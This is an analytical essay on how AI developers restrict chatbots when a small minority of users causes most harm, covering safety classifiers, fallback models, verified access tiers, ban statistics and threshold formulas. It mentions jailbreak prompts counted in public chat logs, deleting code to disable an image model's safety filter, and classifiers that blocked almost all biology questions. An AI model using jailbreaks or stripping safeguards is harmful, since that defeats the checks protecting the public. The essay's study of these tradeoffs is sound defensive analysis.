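# Restricting AI products when a small minority of users causes most of the harm

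## What can a developer restrict, and for whom?

AI products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their developers, the companies that build them, offer much the same product to students, nurses, programmers and fraudsters. Most users do nothing harmful with it, but a small share, the *high-risk minority*, use it in ways that lead to serious harm to themselves or others. A developer usually cannot tell from one message whether a user belongs to this minority.

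Developers set *default safeguards*, the restrictions that apply to a user they know nothing in particular about. A *blanket restriction* applies equally to every user. Under *differentiated access*, some users get more capabilities than others, depending on who they are or how they behave. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about which approach works better, and the answer may depend on the kind of harm.

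Suppose a company hires a security professional to look for weaknesses in its software, and a criminal wants to break into the same company to extort money. Both paste in the same program and type "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this request as an example because the answer could help someone repair the software or break into it. A *dual-use request* like this could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and its wording gives little indication of which. Anthropic, explaining the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, says the difference depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

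That difference matters much more now. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks on them, even in many well-defended systems, without human direction.

Beneficial and dangerous research can also look alike in biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and adds that sophisticated attackers know about this ambiguity and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

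How much a harmful answer matters depends on its *uplift*, meaning how much more harm a person can do with the product than with what is available elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with a software flaw called Log4Shell. It assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a model that could would have given attackers a great deal of uplift. The same ability gives them none today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Uplift can therefore fall even if the model doesn't change, and a restriction that made sense at launch can become pointless a year later.

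### Malicious users and at-risk users

The high-risk minority consists of *malicious users*, who use the product to harm others, and *at-risk users*, who may be harmed by using it. The usual examples of at-risk users are minors and people in a mental health crisis.

Malicious users know what they are doing and will lie to get access. A criminal loses nothing by typing "I am a security researcher", so the developer should give that claim little weight until it has checked it against evidence. At-risk users may not know that they are at risk, so there is often no false claim to catch. A security professional who keeps running into refusals has a reason to prove who they are, and the developer can keep the default strict and wait for applications. Because hardly anyone applies to be treated as vulnerable, the developer has to notice at-risk users itself or make the default safe enough for those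 it misses.

An experiment in *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how hard noticing is. The researchers asked three leading models of 2025 health and money questions of the kind people post on Reddit. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another AI model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one. The same answers that scored 5 ("safe") without a profile scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for a highly vulnerable user.

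The researchers then added up to five personal facts to the question itself, and scores for the most vulnerable profiles rose only to almost 4. The facts that users said they would disclose were nearly the same as those professionals thought most relevant, and choosing one set over the other made no significant difference. No human experts checked the scoring model, so the exact numbers are weak evidence. But the direction was the same for all three models and both subjects, which suggests that vulnerable users can't protect themselves just by explaining their situation.

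The two groups also need different remedies. Refusal works as a safeguard against criminals, but it may leave someone who is thinking about suicide worse off. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, to teach the model how to respond in such conversations rather than refuse them. The groups overlap somewhat (a 14-year-old who enters a false birth year is both at risk and lying), but a tool built for one often does little for the other.

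### The control points

A developer can act at several points, from training a model to dealing with a user who has misused it. During training, the developer can teach the model to refuse certain requests, or it can filter the training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Developers can also use *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. A *false positive* is a harmless request or user wrongly treated as harmful, and a *false negative* is a harmful one wrongly let through. Developers can reduce false negatives by deliberately blocking a band of probably harmless requests, called the *safety margin*, but this increases false positives. Anthropic made the margin so wide at the launch of Fable 5 that the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. The right width depends partly on the *base rate*, the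 share of requests or users that are harmful before any check.

Instead of refusing a flagged request, a developer can send it to a less capable model, which is called *fallback*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works for the Fable series, up to Fable 5.2. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. The classifiers that flag requests also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user didn't type can trigger them.

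Other controls limit how much a person can do. Rate limits cap the number of requests in a given period, which helps most against harms that need volume, such as spam. Feature removal takes away one function and leaves the rest. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, it built a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

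An *access tier* is one level in a differentiated access scheme, with its own entry conditions and permissions. Developers place people in tiers using *trust signals*, which are any evidence that changes the estimated chance that a user will cause harm, such as account history or a known employer. *Verification* is stronger because the developer checks a claim about identity, age, employer or profession against evidence. *Know-your-customer (KYC) checks*, a practice taken from banking, are identity and background checks on customers.

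A user's level of access can greatly change the answer they get. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for a working demonstration of an attack on a published security flaw. The default user gets a warning or a safer substitute, such as a tool that checks for affected versions, while the verified defender gets the working code.

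Finally, a developer can monitor accounts and suspend them. Monitoring can detect patterns that no single message reveals. Anthropic, for example, summarizes individual interactions and then checks the summaries for signs of misuse across an account, such as an automated propaganda operation made up of innocuous-looking posts. A developer that finds misuse can warn the user, close the account or go to the police. Suspension works only if the user cannot easily open a new account, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its main safety policy, lists identity checks that stop banned users from returning at scale.

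Monitoring and suspension are forms of *accountability after the fact*, in which the person gets the capability first and answers for its use later. Access tiers are differentiated access by definition. The remaining controls are differentiated access if the developer adjusts them to the user, but not if it applies them equally to everyone.

| Control point | As a blanket restriction | As differentiated access |
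|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | One model refuses the same requests from everyone | Vetted users get a separately trained, more permissive model |
| Safety classifier | One boundary for all accounts | Fewer blocks for verified professionals |
| Fallback | Every flagged request goes to the weaker model | Approved users stay on the stronger model |
| Rate limit | The same cap for all | A higher cap for trusted customers |
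| Feature removal | Nobody gets the feature | Only suspect accounts lose it |

OpenAI grouped its safeguards against malicious users in a similar way. The company could argue that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model ("robustness"), that monitors will stop or catch them before the harm grows too large ("usage monitoring"), or that the people with access will not cause severe harm with it ("trust-based access"). One of these arguments, or several together, could be enough for a given route to harm. Under that policy, a developer could loosen refusals for people it had good reason to trust without lowering the standard of safety.

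OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the safeguards have changed little. In August 2026, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, still listed monitoring and access control as the two deployment-stage safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, again pairs blocking with monitoring.

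### Why the developer's servers matter

What a developer can restrict, and for whom, depends almost entirely on where the model runs. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file. This approach is called *structured access*, and its standard statement is in *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022).

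Withholding part of the file is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had full use of it. Shevlane concludes that no amount of information about a dual-use technology enables only its beneficial uses.

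Shevlane separates *use controls*, which govern who may use a system and for what, from *modification and reproduction controls*, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Both are far easier to maintain when the model stays on the developer's servers and users access it over the internet. The developer can then require a login, offer tiers of access, set quotas, watch for abuse, ban violators and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

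Developers lose most of these options when they let people download a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. They also describe how two researchers changed drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, the software listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical weapons.

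A developer can build some protections into a model that people download. Filtering the training data leaves gaps that users must work to fill. Shevlane also describes ways to encrypt the weights or make them hard to retrain, but calls the whole effort an uphill struggle. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back.

Two arrangements fall in between. Under *zero data retention*, the developer runs the model but keeps no copy of a customer's requests and answers. Customers may also reach a model through another company's platform. In both cases, the developer can see less about who is using the model and why. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that access to its more permissive models may come with limits in these cases.

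One objection to structured access is that it leaves a few companies to decide who may do what. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. He adds that giving everyone the model file would not spread that power anyway, because each recipient could use the model but would have no say over how others use it. This reply is convincing only where such bodies exist and have real authority over the developer.

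### When is a restriction worth its cost?

A developer should not necessarily restrict something just because it can. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell write that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Their example is a ban on text about violence, which also stops people from analysing or writing novels with violence in them. When researchers are restricted, fewer outsiders can examine what the models do.

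They express the tradeoff as a product of four fractions:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

The product of the fractions is the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the value that it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. Suppose there is one misuse for every 10,000 uses, and a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The first two fractions then multiply to 0.1, so the restriction is worthwhile only if the share of misuse it prevents is more than ten times the share of ordinary use it prevents. If a misuse could kill thousands of people, the second fraction is so large that even a poorly targeted restriction is worthwhile.

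Differentiated access changes the third fraction. Exempting verified security professionals from a restriction reduces the share of good uses caught. If criminals also pass verification, it reduces the share of misuses caught too, and whether the fraction rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages: someone acquires a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces a response. They do not treat restricting the capability as the first resort, because measures at the later stages are usually better targeted. By then there is evidence of what the person made and what they did with it, and most law enforcement works this way. Restricting the capability becomes more attractive when the later measures are too weak, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate users. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung,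 Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a journal version, keeps these conditions. Biological weapons plausibly meet the first two, since little can be done for the victims afterwards, while spam meets neither.

Their argument covers only part of the high-risk minority, because they define misuse as intentional, which leaves out teenagers and people in crisis. Weighing the harm prevented against the value lost also works reasonably well for at-risk users. The preference for acting late does not, because punishment after the fact can deter a fraudster but can't help someone who has already harmed themselves with the product's help.

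## How concentrated is the harm among users?

Aiming restrictions at a small minority makes sense if that minority causes or suffers most of the harm. Published figures support part of this premise. In a given week, well under 1% of ChatGPT users show signs of a serious mental health crisis, and Anthropic has traced several large data thefts to a handful of groups. But no published study appears to have measured how much of the harm comes from what share of a chatbot's users. The available figures measure other things, which are easily confused with one another.

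### Four quantities

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email in which a bank tells its customers to confirm their passwords. If the developer's software flags the account, this person becomes a *user who shows a signal*. This is probably also a *request that breaks a rule*, since developers prohibit help with fraud. If the person sends the email and a customer loses their savings, that is *harm that occurred*. It is *harm that the product caused* only to the extent that the fraud would have failed, or done less damage, without the chatbot. If the person instead uses the email to train bank staff to recognise fraud, there may be a signal and a broken rule but no harm.

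Developers can count signals and rule-breaking in their own logs, but harm usually happens elsewhere, and they may never hear of it. Measuring how much of that harm the product caused is harder still, because it requires estimating what would have happened without it. Most published figures therefore describe signals and rule-breaking.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

The main estimates for at-risk users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

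| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

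OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, reviewing its definitions with outside clinicians, and estimating how much real traffic fits them. It calls the results initial estimates that may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the conversations are rare.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and that the detection system finds 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 235 people in total. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, the total will be 634. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it gives no error rates with its estimates. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 0.15% figure is too high or too low, or by how much.

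A weekly figure is also a poor guide to the yearly total. That total could range from about 1.2 million, if the same people are in crisis every week, to many times that, if different people are in crisis in different weeks.

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates. ChatGPT had around 900 million users by April 2026, according to *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), Better Internet for Kids' record of a meeting between the company and European online-safety groups. If that is a weekly count and the rates have not changed, about 1.35 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning and about 630,000 signs of psychosis or mania.

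The shares of messages are much lower than the shares of users because people in distress also use ChatGPT for ordinary things. If users with strong emotional attachment send as many messages as everyone else, only about one in five of their messages shows it, and the same assumption gives about one in seven for psychosis or mania. This calculation isn't possible for the suicide figures, because the message count includes implicit signs and the user count doesn't. The low shares of messages are another reason to monitor whole accounts as well as single messages.

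All of these numbers count signals, not harm caused by ChatGPT. The 1.2 million include people ChatGPT helped and people it harmed, as well as people it did not affect. OpenAI estimates that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update reduced the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65%. It does not give the rate before the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people received a bad answer.

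### Harmful requests in public chat logs

Researchers outside AI companies can study conversations that users have agreed to make public. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to the models behind ChatGPT to anyone who let them record the chats. From April 2023 to May 2024, they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, a rough count of users.

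The researchers ran two automated toxicity detectors over the logs. At least one detector flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When they checked messages that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic, so each detector misses many toxic messages that the other finds.

The ten per cent figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because it measures something different. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, so the tool flagged about 0.7% of all user messages only for other reasons. The second detector, Detoxify, scores text for qualities such as obscenity, threats and insults. It can therefore rate an erotic story that hurts no one as toxic and miss a politely worded request for help with a fraud.

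The result also depends heavily on who uses the product, so a rate measured on one product is a poor guide to another. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, where nobody needed an account, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection, covers several chatbots. Between 6.8% and 9.7% of its conversations contain toxic messages from users, depending on the detector. The rate was about 3% to 4% for Perplexity and 11% to 13% for Grok.

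Even a flag for toxicity can be wrong. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 conversations from another public collection that OpenAI's moderation tool had scored as highly toxic. They disagreed with the score in 8% of cases. One false positive was a programmer's question about how to "remove these children", meaning elements of a web page. The tool also missed serious cases, such as a request for a sexual story about a 13-year-old, which it gave a score of zero.

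WildChat offers a little evidence about concentration. It counts uses of the seven most common *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. In the most extreme case, 211 users sent the same jailbreak 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. At most 1,297 users, about 0.6% of the addresses in the collection, sent the seven jailbreaks a total of 9,845 times. So a few people did most of this particular kind of rule-breaking, though jailbreak names such as "NsfwGPT" and "EroticaChan" suggest that many of them wanted erotica.

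A researcher could use the same data to rank every address by its number of harmful requests and calculate the share sent by the top 1%. Zhao and colleagues do not report that share, and no later study of chatbot logs appears to report one.

### Banned accounts and abuse reports

The largest published numbers on malicious users are counts of bans. Anthropic has released its count every six months, first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 updates.

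| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse is very unlikely to have grown at the same rate, because a ban count depends on enforcement as well as misuse. It equals the number of accounts that break the rules, multiplied by the share that the developer catches and bans, plus the accounts it bans by mistake. If a developer doubles the share it catches, it bans twice as many rule-breaking accounts even if users behave as before.

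In 2025, Anthropic described the count as bans for breaking its usage policy. The 2026 updates also mention its terms of service and its list of supported countries, so the total can include people banned only because they live in an unsupported country. But this wider description already applied to the 1.45 million figure, so it doesn't explain the increase that followed.

Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed in late 2025 and about 11% in early 2026. The increase may be because its detection became less accurate or its reviewers became more lenient. In both periods, there were fewer than 4 appeals for every 100 bans. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but an innocent user may not bother either.

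These bans also can't be converted into a share of users, because Anthropic does not give a user total alongside them and the number of accounts can differ from the number of people. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). Offenders can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an attacker who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A count of offending accounts would attribute those attacks to the company whose key was stolen.

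OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no comparable worldwide total. The company reports its enforcement in the EU under the Digital Services Act, the bloc's law on online platforms. But one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and warnings are listed under "suspension", according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases. In one, a "small set of accounts", probably from China, asked about US federal buildings and face-swapping software, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

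Child-safety reports are easier to interpret because they concern a narrow category of crime. US companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. OpenAI says it sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Reports rose 69%, but ChatGPT's user numbers roughly doubled in about the same time, so the number of reports per user probably fell.

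The 2026 figure amounts to about one report for every 7,000 users. OpenAI must have reported a smaller share of its users than that, because several reports can concern the same person. The share who committed such offences could be larger, since OpenAI can report only what it detects.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Those images existed before users uploaded them, so Claude did not cause the abuse they show. For many reports, even the role of AI is unclear. NCMEC's *The work never stops* notes that more than 133,000 of the reports NCMEC received in 2025 had some link to generative AI but too little information to determine how anyone had used it.

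### Which harms come from a few people?

The evidence for concentration is strongest in cybercrime. Anthropic's September report describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a separate operation, a suspected Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Both attacks did actual harm, with many victims for each attacker. However, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show what share of all AI-assisted crime such groups commit.

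Even among accounts that Anthropic has banned for malicious hacking, the most worrying behaviour is uncommon. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 such accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had the highest average risk scores of any group in the analysis. The scores measure how concerning an account's behaviour was, and the researchers say the scores do not predict whether an attack would succeed.

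This minority may be growing. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. Anthropic reported in September that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If that continues, serious cybercrime could become less concentrated.

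Fraud is harder to judge. In October 2025, OpenAI said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison suggests that most conversations about scams are harmless, but it doesn't measure how many fraudsters there are or how much each of them steals.

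Abusive language appears to be less concentrated, at least on social media. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that most Twitter users post little toxic material but a significant fraction post at least some, so removing toxic posts affects far more than a small group of extreme users. Studies of social networks of AI agents had mixed results. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that ten accounts produced 20.5% of the harmful content on a network called Moltbook. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that most toxic posts came from moderately toxic accounts, as earlier research had found for humans. AI agents are weak evidence about people, and public posts differ from private chats, but these results are a reason not to assume that every kind of harm comes from a few accounts.

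Emotional dependence is the hardest case for the premise that a small minority of users causes most of the harm. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran two studies, one by OpenAI on its own platform and one with the MIT Media Lab. For the platform study, they followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and used automated classifiers to detect emotional cues in their conversations, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Most users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth did so regularly, and for a small number of people, more than half of all conversations contained a given cue.

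That is the closest thing to a per-user measurement of how concentrated harm is for a chatbot. But it covers only heavy users, and an emotional cue, such as telling a chatbot about a bad day, may not mean the person was harmed.

The other study measured well-being directly. The researchers assigned people to one of nine combinations of mode (text or voice) and conversation type, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The participants who used it longest socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. These changes were significant in the highest tenths by usage. A tenth of users is more than 60 times the 0.15% in OpenAI's estimate.

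On average, participants also ended the month less lonely but socialising less with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study had no comparison group without it, and the researchers did not control how long anyone used it. Heavy use may have made people dependent, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The study therefore can't show how much of the change the product caused.

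OpenAI's estimate doesn't show whether the harm is concentrated either, because it counts only users whose attachment looked strong enough to meet its definition. If ChatGPT made 80 million people slightly more isolated, the 0.15% figure might not change. Restrictions on flagged accounts would miss nearly all of those people, while a change to the default, such as OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long sessions, could reach them.

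## How strict should the default be for an unknown user?

Even if a few users cause most of the harm, a developer has to answer requests from users it knows nothing about. How strict it should be depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and how much good an answer would do. Nobody appears to have published reliable values for all three, so the worked examples here use made-up numbers to show how they interact.

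### The threshold for one request

Suppose someone asks a model to find weaknesses in a piece of software. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, H the harm that blocking a harmful request prevents, and B the benefit lost by blocking a harmless one. On average, a block prevents p × H of harm and costs (1 − p) × B of benefit, so the developer should block when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

The developer should block a type of request when p, the share of those requests that are harmful, is above B ÷ (B + H), where B is the benefit of answering a legitimate request and H is the harm from answering a harmful one. If H is 10 times B, the threshold is about 9%. If H is 10,000 times B, the threshold is about 0.01%, so the developer should block a type of request even if only one in 5,000 is harmful.

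Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, give the threshold for treatment as 1 ÷ (r + 1), where r is the harm of wrongly withholding treatment divided by the harm of treating needlessly. Replacing r with H ÷ B gives the same formula.

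Clinicians can rarely put numbers on the harms of both failing to treat and treating needlessly, so Nixon and colleagues apply the rule in reverse. They start from the probability p and work out how many times worse failing to treat would have to be to justify treatment. In one of their cases, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her is at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and Nixon and colleagues judge that it isn't. Similarly, a developer that thinks one in 1,000 requests of some type is harmful only has to judge whether answering a harmful request does more than 999 times as much damage as answering a harmless one does good.

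*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such judgements for cybersecurity. Experts rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage the attack could do, and how much expertise the work takes. These ratings are a rough guide to H. The experts also rate how much the answer could improve someone's defences and how often legitimate users make such requests. Those two ratings are a rough guide to B. If legitimate users almost never make a request, that is weak evidence that p is high.

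The ratings ignore what users say about their purpose, because attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to copy password files from cloud storage and delete the logs. All three refused or complied with the same actions depending on how the researchers introduced the request. The researchers see this as an inconsistency, but it is reasonable to refuse someone who announces a crime, since honest users would hardly ever do that. The mistake is to trust users because they haven't announced one. The framework also relies on judgement. The experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks need, and they had to guess how common requests are.

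### Why most blocks can be wrong

A developer can't ask experts to rate every request, so it uses a safety classifier. Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

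Fewer than 9% of the blocked requests are harmful, even though the classifier makes few mistakes on either harmful or harmless requests. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so blocking a small share of them produces more blocks than blocking most of the harmful ones. Overlooking this is called the *base-rate fallacy*.

The same problem arises in detecting computer intrusions. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a network that produces 1,000,000 log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless entries, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm for one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do, and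 expected staff to start ignoring the alarms.

The same is true of the made-up classifier. If it caught all 1,000 harmful requests instead of 950, the share of its blocks that were correct would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests instead of 1%, that share would rise to 49%.

Some real classifiers produce fewer false positives than the one in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, reports a system that refused 0.05% of real traffic. If the classifier in the example wrongly blocked users at that rate, about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. Anthropic's system screens all traffic with a low-compute check of the model's internal activity, then sends only the suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Classifiers that cover more subjects may not achieve such a low rate.

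A classifier can be wrong in most of its blocks without being too strict. Suppose again that H is 10,000 times B, so the threshold is 0.01%. Without a classifier, every request has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the developer should block them all. With the classifier, the chance is 8.7% for flagged requests and 0.005% for the others. The developer can then let the others through and offer the product, even though about 91% of the blocked requests are harmless.

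However, if H were more than about 20,000 times B, the harm from the 50 missed requests would outweigh the good from all the permitted harmless ones, so it would be better to block everything. Anthropic gave a similar reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, saying that misuse could be catastrophic.

The threshold shows how wide the safety margin should be. A developer should tighten its classifier until the least suspicious request it blocks has a p equal to the threshold. When H is very large, that request is almost certainly harmless.

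So a developer also can't choose between classifiers by their error rates alone. The main score in *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle cybersecurity requests, is the share of safe requests answered plus the share of risky ones refused, minus 1. The made-up classifier would score 0.94, and so would one that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. The stricter classifier stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, so it is better only if H is more than 999 times B. *CyberDualEval* also reports separate scores for usefulness and threat, which are more helpful for this choice.

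### When does an access tier beat a block?

So far, the developer has looked only at requests. It can also check who is asking and give those who pass a full-access tier. Suppose N benign users would each gain B from full access, and M malicious users would each do H of extra harm with it. The tier admits a share q of the benign users and a share r of the malicious users, and the checks cost C in total.

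| Policy | Net value |
|---|---|
| Open access | N × B − M × H |
| Block for everyone | 0 |
| Access tier | q × N × B − r × M × H − C |

The tier beats a block when the benefit to the benign users it admits exceeds the harm from the malicious users it admits, plus the cost of checking:

q × N × B > r × M × H + C

It beats open access when the harm it prevents by keeping malicious users out exceeds the benefit lost by benign users it keeps out, plus the cost of checking:

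(1 − r) × M × H > (1 − q) × N × B + C

Suppose 10,000 benign users would each gain 1 unit of benefit from access, and 10 malicious users would each do 5,000 units of harm. Open access has a net value of 10,000 − 50,000 = −40,000, and blocking everyone has a value of 0. A tier that checks users before admitting them is better than both if it admits 60% of the benign users and each malicious user has a 5% chance of getting in. Its expected value is 6,000 − 2,500 = 3,500, ignoring for now the burden of checking.

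| Harm per malicious user (H) | Open access | Block | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,000 | 0 | 5,950 |
| 5,000 | −40,000 | 0 | 3,500 |
| 1,000,000 | −9,990,000 | 0 | −494,000 |

With these numbers, open access is best if H is below about 420, the tier between 420 and 12,000, and a block above that. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a similar rule for doctors, who should withhold treatment when a disease is unlikely enough, treat at once when it is likely enough, and test only in between. The formulas in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* show that the test's accuracy determines how wide the middle range is. Likewise, if only 1% of malicious users got into the tier, it would remain better than a block until H reached 60,000.

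The share of malicious users admitted, r, matters more as the harm, H, grows. When H is 5,000, the tier becomes worse than a block once r passes 12%. That threshold falls to 0.06%, or about one malicious user in 1,700, when H is 1,000,000. No identity check is likely to be that reliable, if only because people can steal or borrow accounts.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, is more optimistic. If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer, since developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the "overwhelming majority" of adversaries. Wybitul is right about legitimate users, but whether safety suffers depends on H. When H is 1,000,000, a tier that keeps out 99% of malicious users is still worth −94,000.

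Requiring verification where access is now open has a different drawback, because legitimate users lose something they already have. Wybitul argues that this can be worthwhile in pathogen biology, where the possible harm is great and few people would notice the restriction. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

The best default can also depend on the cost of checking users. Wybitul estimates that an ordinary identity check costs under $2 per user. In the example with H at 5,000, the tier loses its advantage over a block if checking all 10,010 users costs more than about 0.35 each, or roughly a third of what a benign user gains from access. Two dollars is a small expense for a professional who will use the model every day, but it may be more than an answer is worth to someone with a single question. More demanding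 checks, such as the biosafety certificates that Wybitul suggests for high-risk biology, cost more.

### How uplift changes the answer

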